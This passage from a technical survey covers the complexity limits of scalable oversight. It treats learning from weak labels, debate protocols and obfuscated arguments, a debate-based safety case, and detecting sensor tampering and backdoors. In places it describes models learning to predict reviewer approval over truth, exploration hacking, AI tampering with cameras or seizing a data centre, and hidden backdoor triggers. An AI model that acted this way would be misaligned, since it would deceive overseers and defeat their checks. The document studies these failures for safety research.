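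If the list had a trillion features, the student would need only about 6,600 labels, but more than a million times as many comparisons. Pretraining therefore helps mainly by shortening the list, because the number of labels grows with the logarithm of the list's length, while the computation grows with the length itself.

### Learning a parity from scratch

The same procedure can learn a parity from scratch, but it must then score the full list of candidates. *A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning* (Misiakiewicz, 2025) describes this procedure for rules that depend on P of d input bits. For a fixed P, scoring every possible set of P bits takes a number of examples proportional to log d, but the running time grows like d^P.

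In the earlier example of a parity on 10 of 1,000 bits, a wrong rule again agrees with the truth half the time, so the calculation above applies to all 3 × 10^23 candidates. If 40 percent of the labels are wrong, about 12,000 labels are enough, roughly three times as many as before. But checking every candidate against them now takes about 3 × 10^27 comparisons.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested whether neural networks, which don't go through a list of possible rules, do better than methods that do. They trained many kinds of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, using stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network on small random batches of examples. Every kind of network learned the rule within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials for some learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk),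 where n is the number of bits, k is the number that count, and α is a small constant. Statistical query algorithms need on the order of n^k queries, so the networks came fairly close to that limit.

They were far from the information-theoretic limit. When 4 of the 30 bits matter, there are only 27,405 possible rules, and about 20 correct labels are usually enough to identify the right one.

The error stayed near 50 percent for most of training and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues argue that the network progressed gradually before the drop rather than finding the answer by chance. None of a million runs finished unusually early, as some would have if the network were searching at random. Their analysis shows that the gradient is slightly different for the weights attached to the relevant bits, and that training steadily amplifies this difference before it affects the error. On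 larger problems, training time grew faster than the original trend predicted.

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, proved that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry learns parities of k out of d bits from about d^(k−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the statistical query limit. For 1,000 bits, that's about a million examples when k is 3 and about 10^27 when k is 10. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) adds that for ReLU networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, there is always some target that full gradient descent can't learn in polynomially many steps, even if most targets are easy.

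If someone picks such a ten-bit parity at random after pretraining, the chance that a ready-made list of a million rules contains it is about 4 in 10^18. The optimistic argument works for concepts that pretraining would tend to teach a model, such as those that help predict text.

### How often does the model produce a good answer?

A language model doesn't come with a list of its concepts, so developers often find out whether it can do something by sampling answers and having someone rate them. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how many samples and ratings this takes.

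Their learner starts from a pretrained base model and can make two kinds of request. It can draw a sample answer to a prompt, and it can ask for a rating of an answer. The number of samples stands in for running time. The learner is looking for the model with the highest average rating, minus a penalty of weight β for moving away from the base model. The ideal model's probabilities have the form

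ideal probability ∝ base probability × e^(score/β)

where the score is a weighted sum of d features of the answer, and the learner has to find the weights.

The coverage coefficient, C, is the largest ratio between the ideal model's probability for an answer and the base model's. If the ideal model gives some answer half the time and the base model gives it once in two million samples, C is at least a million. C is roughly the number of samples it takes to see a good answer from the base model by chance.

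For ratings bounded by 1, the lower bound says that in the worst case, any learner that asks for ratings of fewer than an eighth of all possible answers must draw a number of samples of order at least

min{C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)}

When β is small and there are many features, the two exponentials are huge, and C usually determines the bound.

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden answer that earns a high rating. The learner can steer the model by adjusting its weights, but the hidden answer stays rare unless the weights are almost right. So the learner has to either try exponentially many settings of the weights or draw about C samples from the base model.

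The number of ratings, by contrast, doesn't have to depend on C. In earlier algorithms it grows with the square of the number of features, but nobody knew how to run those algorithms efficiently. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that also needs few ratings and runs in time polynomial in C and the other quantities. It draws many answers from the base model and requests ratings only for those whose features differ enough from those of the answers already rated. It then fits a scoring rule to the ratings and uses it to choose among further samples.

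This means that a company may have enough human judgement but not enough computing power. If one in a million samples is a good answer and each sample has 1,000 tokens (word fragments), finding one takes about a billion tokens, which is affordable. But if a good answer consists of 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, only about one in 10^30 samples gets them all right.

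The lower bound needs no unproved hardness assumption, but it applies only to learners that learn about the model by sampling from it. A learner that read a concept directly from the model's activations could avoid the bound. The paper also includes a theorem that methods that explore only by changing the training objective can't be efficient in both ratings and computation. It relied on a version of the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it needs a new basis.

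Ratings can also become the bottleneck. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) studied answers of N steps with k choices at each step, where only a completely correct answer earns a reward. If the base model does no better than chance on the relevant questions, the learner may need about k^N reward queries, even with the best algorithm. This result differs from that of Foster and colleagues because in their model, rating one answer gives information about others with similar features, whereas here all wrong answers get the same rating.

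Some evidence suggests that coverage matters for real models. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that had first learned the correct derivation reached about 85 percent exact matches after reinforcement learning, while the unmodified model stalled near 10 percent. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives reason for optimism by proving that ordinary next-word training tends to improve coverage, and does so faster than it improves the training objective.

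Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee success with the usual policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of sampled answers that earned high rewards. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example where C is at most 6 at the start but coverage gets worse as the reward rises. Reaching and staying within ε of the best reward then takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε. This limit applies to one family of methods, so it may be only a method gap.

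### When the right concept isn't on the list

If none of the million features is correct, the student will still choose one. Suppose the best of them agrees with the truth 70 percent of the time. It then matches 54 percent of the reviewer's labels. With enough labels, the student will reliably pick this feature and be wrong on 30 percent of programs. A company that knew the reviewer's error rate could notice the problem, because a correct feature should match 60 percent of the labels.

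A model may also have all the parts of a concept without being able to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with three small language models and two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. After training on each operation separately, all three models performed both almost perfectly. But none of them solved any of the 150 problems that required a sequence of two to four operations, even with 64 attempts per problem.

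| Model | Success after reinforcement learning | Same, with 100 examples of combined operations first | Same, with 300 examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 45% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 31% | 87% |

Gemma improved without examples because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems by chance at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. The other two models had no successes to reinforce. These are toy tasks, but the results suggest that a few hundred demonstrations can make a nearly hopeless search easy.

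The most worrying case for oversight is a feature that predicts the reviewer's judgement better than the truth does. Suppose her errors are systematic, and the student has a feature for "this reviewer would approve" that matches 90 percent of her labels, while the correct feature matches 60 percent. The student will learn the approval feature, and more labels will only make that outcome more certain. If future models are as good at predicting people's judgements as Burns and colleagues expect, they may well have this feature.

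More computation doesn't solve this problem, because the weak labels alone aren't enough to determine which feature is the truth, but a few trusted labels are. The two features must disagree on at least 30 percent of programs, so ten randomly chosen programs with correct labels have a 97 percent chance of including one on which the features disagree. In practice, many features may match the weak labels well, but the number of trusted labels needed to choose among them grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

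### Labels on intermediate steps

If the concept is missing, a supervisor may still be able to teach it by labeling the steps that lead to each answer. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved this for parities of half of the d input bits in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022). The supervisor pairs up the relevant bits and gives the parity of each pair, then the parity of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the final answer.

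With these step labels, a simple recurrent network (one that reads its input one item at a time) reaches any error ε > 0 with a network size, number of examples and number of updates that are all polynomial in d and 1/ε. Without them, the error almost always stays close to 50 percent unless the number of updates is exponential in d.

The calculation for choosing from a list shows why. Suppose the answer depends on 512 of 1,024 bits. A learner that sees only final answers must choose among more than 10^306 possible rules. With step labels, it makes 511 separate choices, each among at most about 1.2 million pairs of earlier values. If the labels are correct, about 36 examples are enough for 99 percent confidence in all 511 choices.

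The step labels don't have to be very accurate, as long as the errors are random. If 40 percent of them are wrong, about 5,100 examples are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality. The learner works out the first steps, computes their results, and uses those to work out the next ones. The whole search takes a few trillion comparisons, whereas learning the parity from final answers alone, with 40 percent of them wrong, would be far from feasible at this size.

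The negative half of the theorem covers only full gradient descent, and Gaussian elimination solves the problem anyway if the final labels are correct. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved a similar gap for stochastic gradient descent with limited memory and a fixed number of passes over the data in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*. Their simplified transformer (the type of network behind current language models) needs a number of examples exponential in the number of relevant bits without intermediate steps, but roughly as many examples as there are input bits with them.

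Wies and colleagues extended their positive result to every function computable in polynomial time, provided the supervisor labels the output of every gate in a circuit that computes the function. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time from the final answers alone.

The theorem requires the supervisor to know how to break the problem into steps that each depend on only a few earlier results, and to label every step. For the parity, she has to know which bits count, so she already knows the rule she is teaching. The theorem therefore applies better to teaching a known procedure than to supervising work that nobody understands. Wies and colleagues needed a number of step labels proportional to d for each example, and they leave open whether a fixed number could give a similar advantage.

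She could still train a student that outperforms her. If she knows the procedure but gets 40 percent of single steps wrong, she could almost never carry out 511 steps correctly. Her labels would still be good enough to teach a student the procedure, provided that she judged each step from correct earlier results.

Small errors in what the student learns can add up too. The error on the final answer is at most the sum of the errors on the steps, so guaranteeing 95 percent accuracy over 511 steps requires an error rate of at most about 1 in 10,000 on each step. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for steps that involve chance, which is that learning a chain of M steps reduces to learning a single step with 1/M of the error.

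During training, the supervisor can limit the effect of early mistakes on later steps by supplying the correct result of each earlier step. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, showed that a one-layer transformer then learns the parity in a single update from slightly more than d² examples. When the model had to build on its own results instead, its early mistakes spoiled the later steps. In an experiment where the parity depended on 32 of 64 bits, the model never did better than guessing on the final answer, even with labels for every step. Adding a filter that blocked later steps until the model had learned the earlier ones solved the problem.

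It may be easier for a supervisor to check steps than to supply them. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model, the student proposes each step and the supervisor says only whether the answer is correct so far. For an answer with N steps and k choices at each, this reduces the worst-case number of queries from about k^N to about N × k, ignoring other factors. With 20 steps and 10 choices each, the number falls from 10^20 to 200. The supervisor must be able to recognize a correct step in an unfinished answer, but doesn't need to know it in advance.

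## Does hardness still bind when the AI must show its evidence?

Hardness matters much less when an AI has to support its claims with evidence that an overseer can check quickly. It still matters when the AI claims that something is absent, or when one wrong step would invalidate a long argument, and many safety claims have both features.

### Finding a clique and checking one

Suppose a clique of 60 vertices has been planted in a network of a million. The clique is too small for the best known polynomial-time algorithm to find, and exhaustive search would take about 10^60 steps. But if an AI names the 60 vertices, the overseer only has to check 1,770 pairs to confirm that they are all linked. The list is a certificate that the overseer can rely on without trusting the AI or knowing how it found the clique.

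But the AI still has to find the list. If no efficient algorithm can find the clique, a stronger AI can't find it by computing either. Its advantage may instead come from what it has learned. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that an AI that seems to solve NP-hard problems has probably learned something about the instances that occur in the world.

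An AI may also have the certificate because it created the problem. If it hid a backdoor in a program, it knows the trigger, which would prove at once that the program is unsafe. But it will reveal the trigger only if its training led it to. A second AI, trained to find faults, would reveal the trigger but would first have to search for it.

### Claims that something is absent

Suppose the AI claims that a random network of a million vertices has no clique of 60. The claim is almost certainly true, but the eigenvalue calculation described earlier only rules out cliques much larger than 2,000. A record of an exhaustive search would be far too long to check, and no known kind of certificate for this range is short enough.

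Such a certificate could exist even if no efficient algorithm finds it. An AI might search for months for one that takes seconds to verify. But most theorists believe that NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, differs from coNP, the class in which every "no" has one. If they're right, some claims of absence have no short certificate. That concerns the worst case, so it doesn't settle what is possible for typical networks.

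Some claims that something is absent are easy to check. A fast primality test can confirm that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself, and a machine-checked proof can establish that a program never performs a precisely defined action. "This program contains no backdoor" and "this report leaves out nothing important" are harder to check, partly because nobody has defined them precisely and partly because they cover everything the overseer hasn't looked at.

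### Debate between unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes another way to check such claims. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system only for winning. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

In the network example, one debater (the defender) claims that there is no clique of 60, and the other (the challenger) can win by naming one. If the challenger names none, the judge accepts the claim, so she gets it wrong whenever a clique exists but the challenger fails to find it.

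Longer debates can settle harder questions. A judge limited to polynomial time can settle problems in P by herself, and those in NP if one AI supplies certificates. Irving and colleagues showed that in a debate with polynomially many statements and optimal play, she can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time.

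For example, suppose a defender claims a certain number of primes lie below 2^1000. The defender must also state how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the challenger picks such a half. The defender then splits that half in the same way. After about 1,000 rounds, a single number is left. The judge only has to do some arithmetic and test whether that number is prime.

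The debaters need exact counts that are far beyond any computer, since the best method Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10^150 steps. A challenger that had to guess which half was wrong might have only one chance in 2^1000 of being right every time. Irving and colleagues treat the complexity results as analogies. They say no practical system can achieve optimal play, and they call their hope that nearly optimal play stays honest "far from a solid argument".

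The judge has to read so little that her time isn't the bottleneck. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the debaters have unlimited computing power, she needs to read at most log2 s + 3 bits to judge a computation built from s simple logic gates. The defender writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a trillion gates, that is about 43 bits.

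### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) dropped the assumption that both debaters have unlimited computing time. They require that the honest debater, who argues for the correct answer, can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing time.

They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions in one step. The debaters can predict its answers, but the verifier, which applies the rules of the debate, gets them by asking people. They use two debaters because of this black box. Classical theorems show that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE claim, but those theorems fail when the computation depends on a black box.

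Suppose that solving the problem takes T steps, some of which are human judgements. In the simplest version, the debate has three stages:

1. The defender writes out all T steps.
2. The challenger names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks that step, asking a person if it involves human judgement.

If the defender's answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and an honest challenger can find it by repeating the computation. If every step is right, there is no error for the challenger to identify. The honest debater needs time of order T log T, and the verifier needs time of order l log T, where l is the length of a question to the oracle. The verifier asks the oracle at most one question. The same protocol works when the defender first proposes a solution and then writes out the argument for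 it. A certificate can therefore be far too long for a person to read, provided an AI can write it.

People disagree, so a second version gives each human answer a probability. At each step the defender states the probability of a "yes", and the two debaters draw a random number to decide which answer the computation uses. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they keep the fractional part of the sum, so neither can rig the draw. The challenger can stop at any step and have people test the stated probability.

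This version requires that if the probabilities of people's answers each shift by at most δ, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by at most Kδ, for some constant K. The average of many answers meets this condition with a small K, but a test of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, because changing a single answer reverses the result. The protocol needs on the order of K² human judgements, regardless of how long the computation is. Even with K = 1, however, the protocol as written needs about 20 million judgements to test one disputed step, and it guarantees only that the honest debater wins at least 60 percent of the time. A more careful analysis could probably reduce the number of judgements a great deal.

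The more basic limitation is that the defender must write out an argument whose every step a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful AI may reach correct answers efficiently through computations that cannot be written out this way at a feasible length. An exhaustive search for a clique of 60 is certainly infeasible.

### One flaw in a hundred steps

Recursion looks like a way to avoid writing out a whole argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each of which needs 100 smaller steps to justify it, and each of those needs 100 more before a person can judge it. The full argument has a million steps at the lowest level. In a recursive debate, the challenger picks one step, the defender expands only that one, and they repeat until they reach something a person can judge, so the defender writes just 300 claims.

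Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how this can fail when the defender uses an obfuscated argument. The defender gives a false argument in which 99 of the 100 steps are true, and neither debater can tell which one is false. The challenger may be certain that the conclusion is wrong, but it can only pick a step at random. It picks the flawed step in 1 debate out of 100, and the defender wins the rest.

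If the judge sees only single debates, a false argument wins 99 percent of them and a sound one wins them all. She would need about 300 independent debates for a 95 percent chance of seeing the false one fail. If the defender hides the flaw in the same way at all three levels, the challenger finds it once in a million debates, and the judge would need about three million for the same chance. Running that many is more work than writing out the full argument. She can't reject all long arguments either, because she would reject the sound ones too.

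*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses factoring as an example. A number x is the product of two random primes of about 300 digits each, and the defender claims that x is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal the factors. A judge could run this test herself, so the example represents questions for which she has no such test. The defender splits the numbers from 2 to √x into 100 equal intervals and makes a separate claim for each that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false.

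If the defender kept splitting the interval and the challenger always picked the right part, the challenger would reach the factor after about 150 rounds. It could therefore break RSA encryption, which relies on such numbers being hard to factor. Nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring them on an ordinary computer.

The defender needs average-case hardness, because it has to be able to produce a hard case when it needs one. A few exceptional numbers that are hard to factor wouldn't help it much. A random number is often a poor choice, since half of all numbers are even, but the product of two random large primes is almost always a good one. In the terms used earlier for planted problems, detection is easy in this example and recovery is hard. If the example used a planted clique in the hard range instead, the challenger probably wouldn't even know that the defender's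 claim was false.

The problem also occurs outside cryptography. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, which suggests that debaters may come to use them in some settings.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate removes the need to locate the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks the question down, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. The protocol goes as follows:

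1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol compares the new probabilities with the old one. The prover gains if the old one was off in the direction it named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
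5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. At the lowest level, a human judgement takes the place of new probabilities.

The prover also receives a small starting reward if its answer matches one drawn at random using the estimator's first probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

In the example with 100 steps, suppose the estimator says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 99 percent. The prover picks a step and says that 99 percent is too low. If the step is true, the prover gains 0.01, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.99. It can't tell which step is false, so its expected gain is

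0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The false argument therefore earns nothing, although neither side has found the flaw.

When an argument of the same form is sound, the estimator does better by denying its true conclusion. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but the estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The prover can pick any step, say that 99 percent is too low, and gain 0.01. If the estimator had answered truthfully, the prover would have received the starting payment instead, which might be 1/16, or about 0.06, with typical settings.

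The protocol therefore needs stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The changes may be correlated in any way. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps, ρ is 100, because changing one step at random affects each with probability 1 percent but always overturns the conclusion. Now suppose that a conclusion needs the support of most of 99 studies, and 66 support it. Overturning it takes 17 of those 66, about a quarter, so ρ is about 4. (The original paper defined stability incorrectly. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and a version from July 2026 corrects it.)

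The main theorem has two parts. If the prover has a ρ-stable argument with d levels and can answer every subclaim in it, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, some estimator of limited size holds the prover's average earnings to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η can be as small as we like if the estimator is large enough. Wrong answers therefore reduce the prover's earnings. This second part holds even when the prover's arguments are unstable, so instability costs usefulness but not safety.

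The guarantee is demanding. With ρ = 4 and five levels, a prover that is always right earns as little as 1/4,096 per debate. The theorem guarantees that the prover is right on more than 95 percent of questions only if there are stable arguments that the prover can answer in full on all but about one question in 400,000. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, so the prover has to split its argument into small groups of subclaims.

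The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, not how to find it. It constructs the estimator by starting from uniform guesses and correcting them whenever the prover could tell them from the truth. The number of corrections is limited, which keeps the estimator small. But choosing each correction requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure on hard questions. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good estimator.

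The stability condition excludes any argument that one error would overturn, such as a long mathematical proof or a legal argument that depends on every link in a chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof checker such as Lean handle mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. The theorem also covers only questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time with access to human judgement. The claim "there is no clique of 60" isn't known to have such a proof.

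### Can another protocol avoid the problem?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and answers each one. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the defender loses. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more, and the debate continues on that one. A person judges the last subclaim.

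If the defender's original answer is wrong, one such debate catches the error with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. The challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, while the earlier protocol only guarantees good behavior on average. The table gives the chance of catching a false claim for several forms of argument.

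| What the defender claims | Sensitivity | Chance of a catch, one level | Chance of a catch, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 100 necessary steps are true | 100 | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50 of 99 studies support a conclusion that needs a majority | 50 | 2% | 1 in 310 million |
| 66 of 99 studies support it | About 4 | About 25% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All of three safeguards work, when one would be enough | 1 | 100% | 100% |

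The last row is the easiest to check. Its conclusion is false only if all three subclaims are false, so the challenger can pick any of them.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, a checker that is right at least 90 percent of the time needs at least 80 judgements, including any that the challenger predicts for itself. This bound doesn't depend on any hardness assumption. The bound could fail if the challenger knew something about the steps without having to ask. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use such knowledge.

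"No line of this program is malicious" is a claim with one necessary step for each line, so its sensitivity is as high as possible. An AI can still read a million lines, and if a single line reveals the fault, the challenger can find it and a person can confirm it, as in doubly-efficient debate. But if a fault shows up only in a combination of lines, the number of judgements becomes infeasible, because a million lines contain about 5 × 10^11 pairs and 1.7 × 10^17 triples. A developer may do better to argue from redundancy, as in the last row of the table, by claiming that several separate safeguards would each stop any backdoor, though each of those claims would need its own support.

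Stability also helps when there is only one AI. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that debate assumes two equally capable systems, at least one of which is truthful. Their protocols use a single prover and work for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers change. The prover supplies a record of the answers it used, and the verifier checks a few of them with people. If ε is 1 percent, the most efficient version needs on the order of 100 human judgements. That version protects only against provers limited to polynomial time, so here computational hardness helps the overseer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such protocol works for all computations that use an oracle, again because a result can depend on every answer being right.

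### Training debaters

These theorems mostly describe what good debaters could do, not whether training produces them. Lechner and colleagues study debaters that must learn the judge's standards from her verdicts. They find cases in which two competing debaters can't learn to answer correctly, while two cooperating ones make only a constant number of mistakes.

Each wrong verdict by the judge can also cause several mistakes by the learner. For any fixed number d above 1, Lechner and colleagues constructed problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, that is 1,000 mistakes, up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, 100 wrong labels would cause little more than 100 mistakes. Wrong verdicts may do less damage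 in typical debates, because these problems were specially built.

Experiments so far provide little evidence about computational hardness because most of them limit what the judge can see, not how much it can compute. In the first, in 2018, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when debating programs chose the pixels. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most findings about debate come from similar settings, in which the judge can't see reference material. It uses expert-level questions to test an alternative to debate in which the systems try to narrow their disagreement instead of trying to win. A test of computational hardness would give the judge all the evidence but make flaws difficult to find.

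### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI has sketched one for an AI research agent trained by debate. The agent would work in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and then send back a report. The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them.
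- Debaters that play this way give wrong answers on at most a small share of questions.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
- Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim requires human judgements that reliably favor correct answers and a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. For the protocol, the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate and its stability condition. For the first claim, the developer has to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. UK AISI doesn't yet know how to guarantee this, and doesn't think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument along these lines.

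The fourth claim limits where a developer could use the argument. Prover-estimator debate bounds the average error rate, which is enough if harm builds up slowly over many bad answers, but not if a single bad answer could be catastrophic. UK AISI therefore restricts the sketch to low-stakes settings, where a few wrong decisions can do only a little damage.

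## Can an efficient overseer tell which process inside a model produced an answer?

An efficient overseer can tell which process produced an answer in some simple classes of models, but almost certainly can't in some deliberately built ones. Nobody knows which of these large trained models resemble. An overseer who has a model's weights has all the information she needs, so she is limited only by how much she can compute from them.

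Suppose a company uses an AI to repair software. The AI considers many possible changes to a program and uses a predictor, a model that forecasts test results, to choose one that should pass every test. A change can pass because it fixes the program or because it rewrites the tests. The predictor forecasts "pass" in both cases, and the company needs to know which of these reasons led to the forecast.

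In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Paul Christiano asked whether an efficient algorithm can always tell apart two clearly different mechanisms that lead to the same output. For example, a powerful AI might choose its actions by predicting what cameras will show. The cameras can show smiling people because people are happy or because someone has tampered with the cameras. If tampering is easier than making people happy, a search for actions with good predicted pictures will tend to find tampering.

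### The Fermat test

His best example of a hard case comes from number theory. To test whether n is prime, the Fermat test picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether a^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, whatever a is. Most other numbers fail for many choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice.

The smallest Carmichael number is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If a prime p doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So a^560 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these primes that doesn't divide a, and multiplying by a shows that a^561 and a leave the same remainder. If the prime does divide a, both remainders are 0. Therefore a^561 and a also leave the same remainder when divided by 561.

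Primes and Carmichael numbers both pass because p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides the number n. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime divisor is itself, whereas a Carmichael number has several prime divisors, each of which happens to satisfy it.

Below one million, 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat test for every a, so a number that passes is almost always prime. Searching for a prime with a particular property can reverse those odds. Suppose only one prime in a million has the property, but half of all Carmichael numbers do. Below one million, we would expect about 0.08 primes and about 21 Carmichael numbers to have it, so a search that relied on the Fermat test would almost certainly return a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions with good predicted pictures could end up tampering with cameras, even if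 tampering was extremely rare in the predictor's training data.

The Miller-Rabin test is better because it also checks smaller powers of a. When n = 561 and a = 2, the remainder is 1 for 2^280 and 67 for 2^140. So 67 is a square root of 1 in this arithmetic (67² = 8 × 561 + 1). If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 can't be prime.

Primality is therefore not a counterexample, and Christiano wrote that he didn't have one. But even if a good test exists, training may not produce it. People knew the Fermat test long before anyone found a stronger one in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive the stronger test from it automatically. The stronger tests are also somewhat more complicated, so training might well produce a model that uses the Fermat test and never learns to recognize Carmichael numbers.

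Christiano guessed there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. One reason for doubt is that a claim about all circuits would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and much else. Nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely, so the lack of a counterexample is only weak evidence for the claim.

### Ways around the problem

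If no efficient algorithm can recognize tampering, interpretability research can't find one, however well it explains the rest of the model. Rewarding honest answers doesn't help either, because training can't produce an efficient model that recognizes tampering if none exists. Debate has the same weakness if the best way to plan relies on an opaque predictor, since neither debater can explain why a prediction looks good.

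One of Christiano's suggestions is to make tampering harder than the task itself, by installing many redundant sensors and having other AI systems look for ways to fool them. The overseer could then reject any plan whose records contain something odd that the AI could have avoided. But if a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, an AI that seized the data centre could write any reading there. Christiano also found it frightening to depend on only the balance of physical power to stop the most capable systems from tampering, when they would do so if they could.

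A more modest goal is to make the sensors so hard to fool that nobody would do it by accident. Tampering would then require a planner that aims at it, and that planner might contain a detectable difference between tampering and doing the task, even if the predictor doesn't. The second claim is doubtful because a planner, like the predictor, might work without distinguishing the two. But the primality example doesn't carry over easily to planners, so they may differ from predictors here.

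The last suggestion is that researchers try to define what it means for an AI to "know" that it is tampering, design methods that catch every case it knows about, and then check that it understands its situation well enough for those methods to apply. The reasoning is that a predictor that handled human faces the way the Fermat test handles primes would be strange, because it would have a very weak grasp of what a face is. Nobody has a suitable definition of knowledge yet.

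### A game with backdoors

Theorists can say much more about a narrower version of the question. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the following game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model from a known class of models.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but agree with the original on all but a small share ε of inputs.
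4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original model with a random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger. She sees the complete model and has to say which pair she received.

The defender only has to recognize the trigger when it arrives, not find it beforehand. The random draw in step 2 prevents the attacker from choosing the original model to suit the trigger. Otherwise, he could pick one that already gave an odd answer on the trigger and remove the oddity. The "backdoored" model would then be the normal one, and the defender could have no way to tell the two cases apart.

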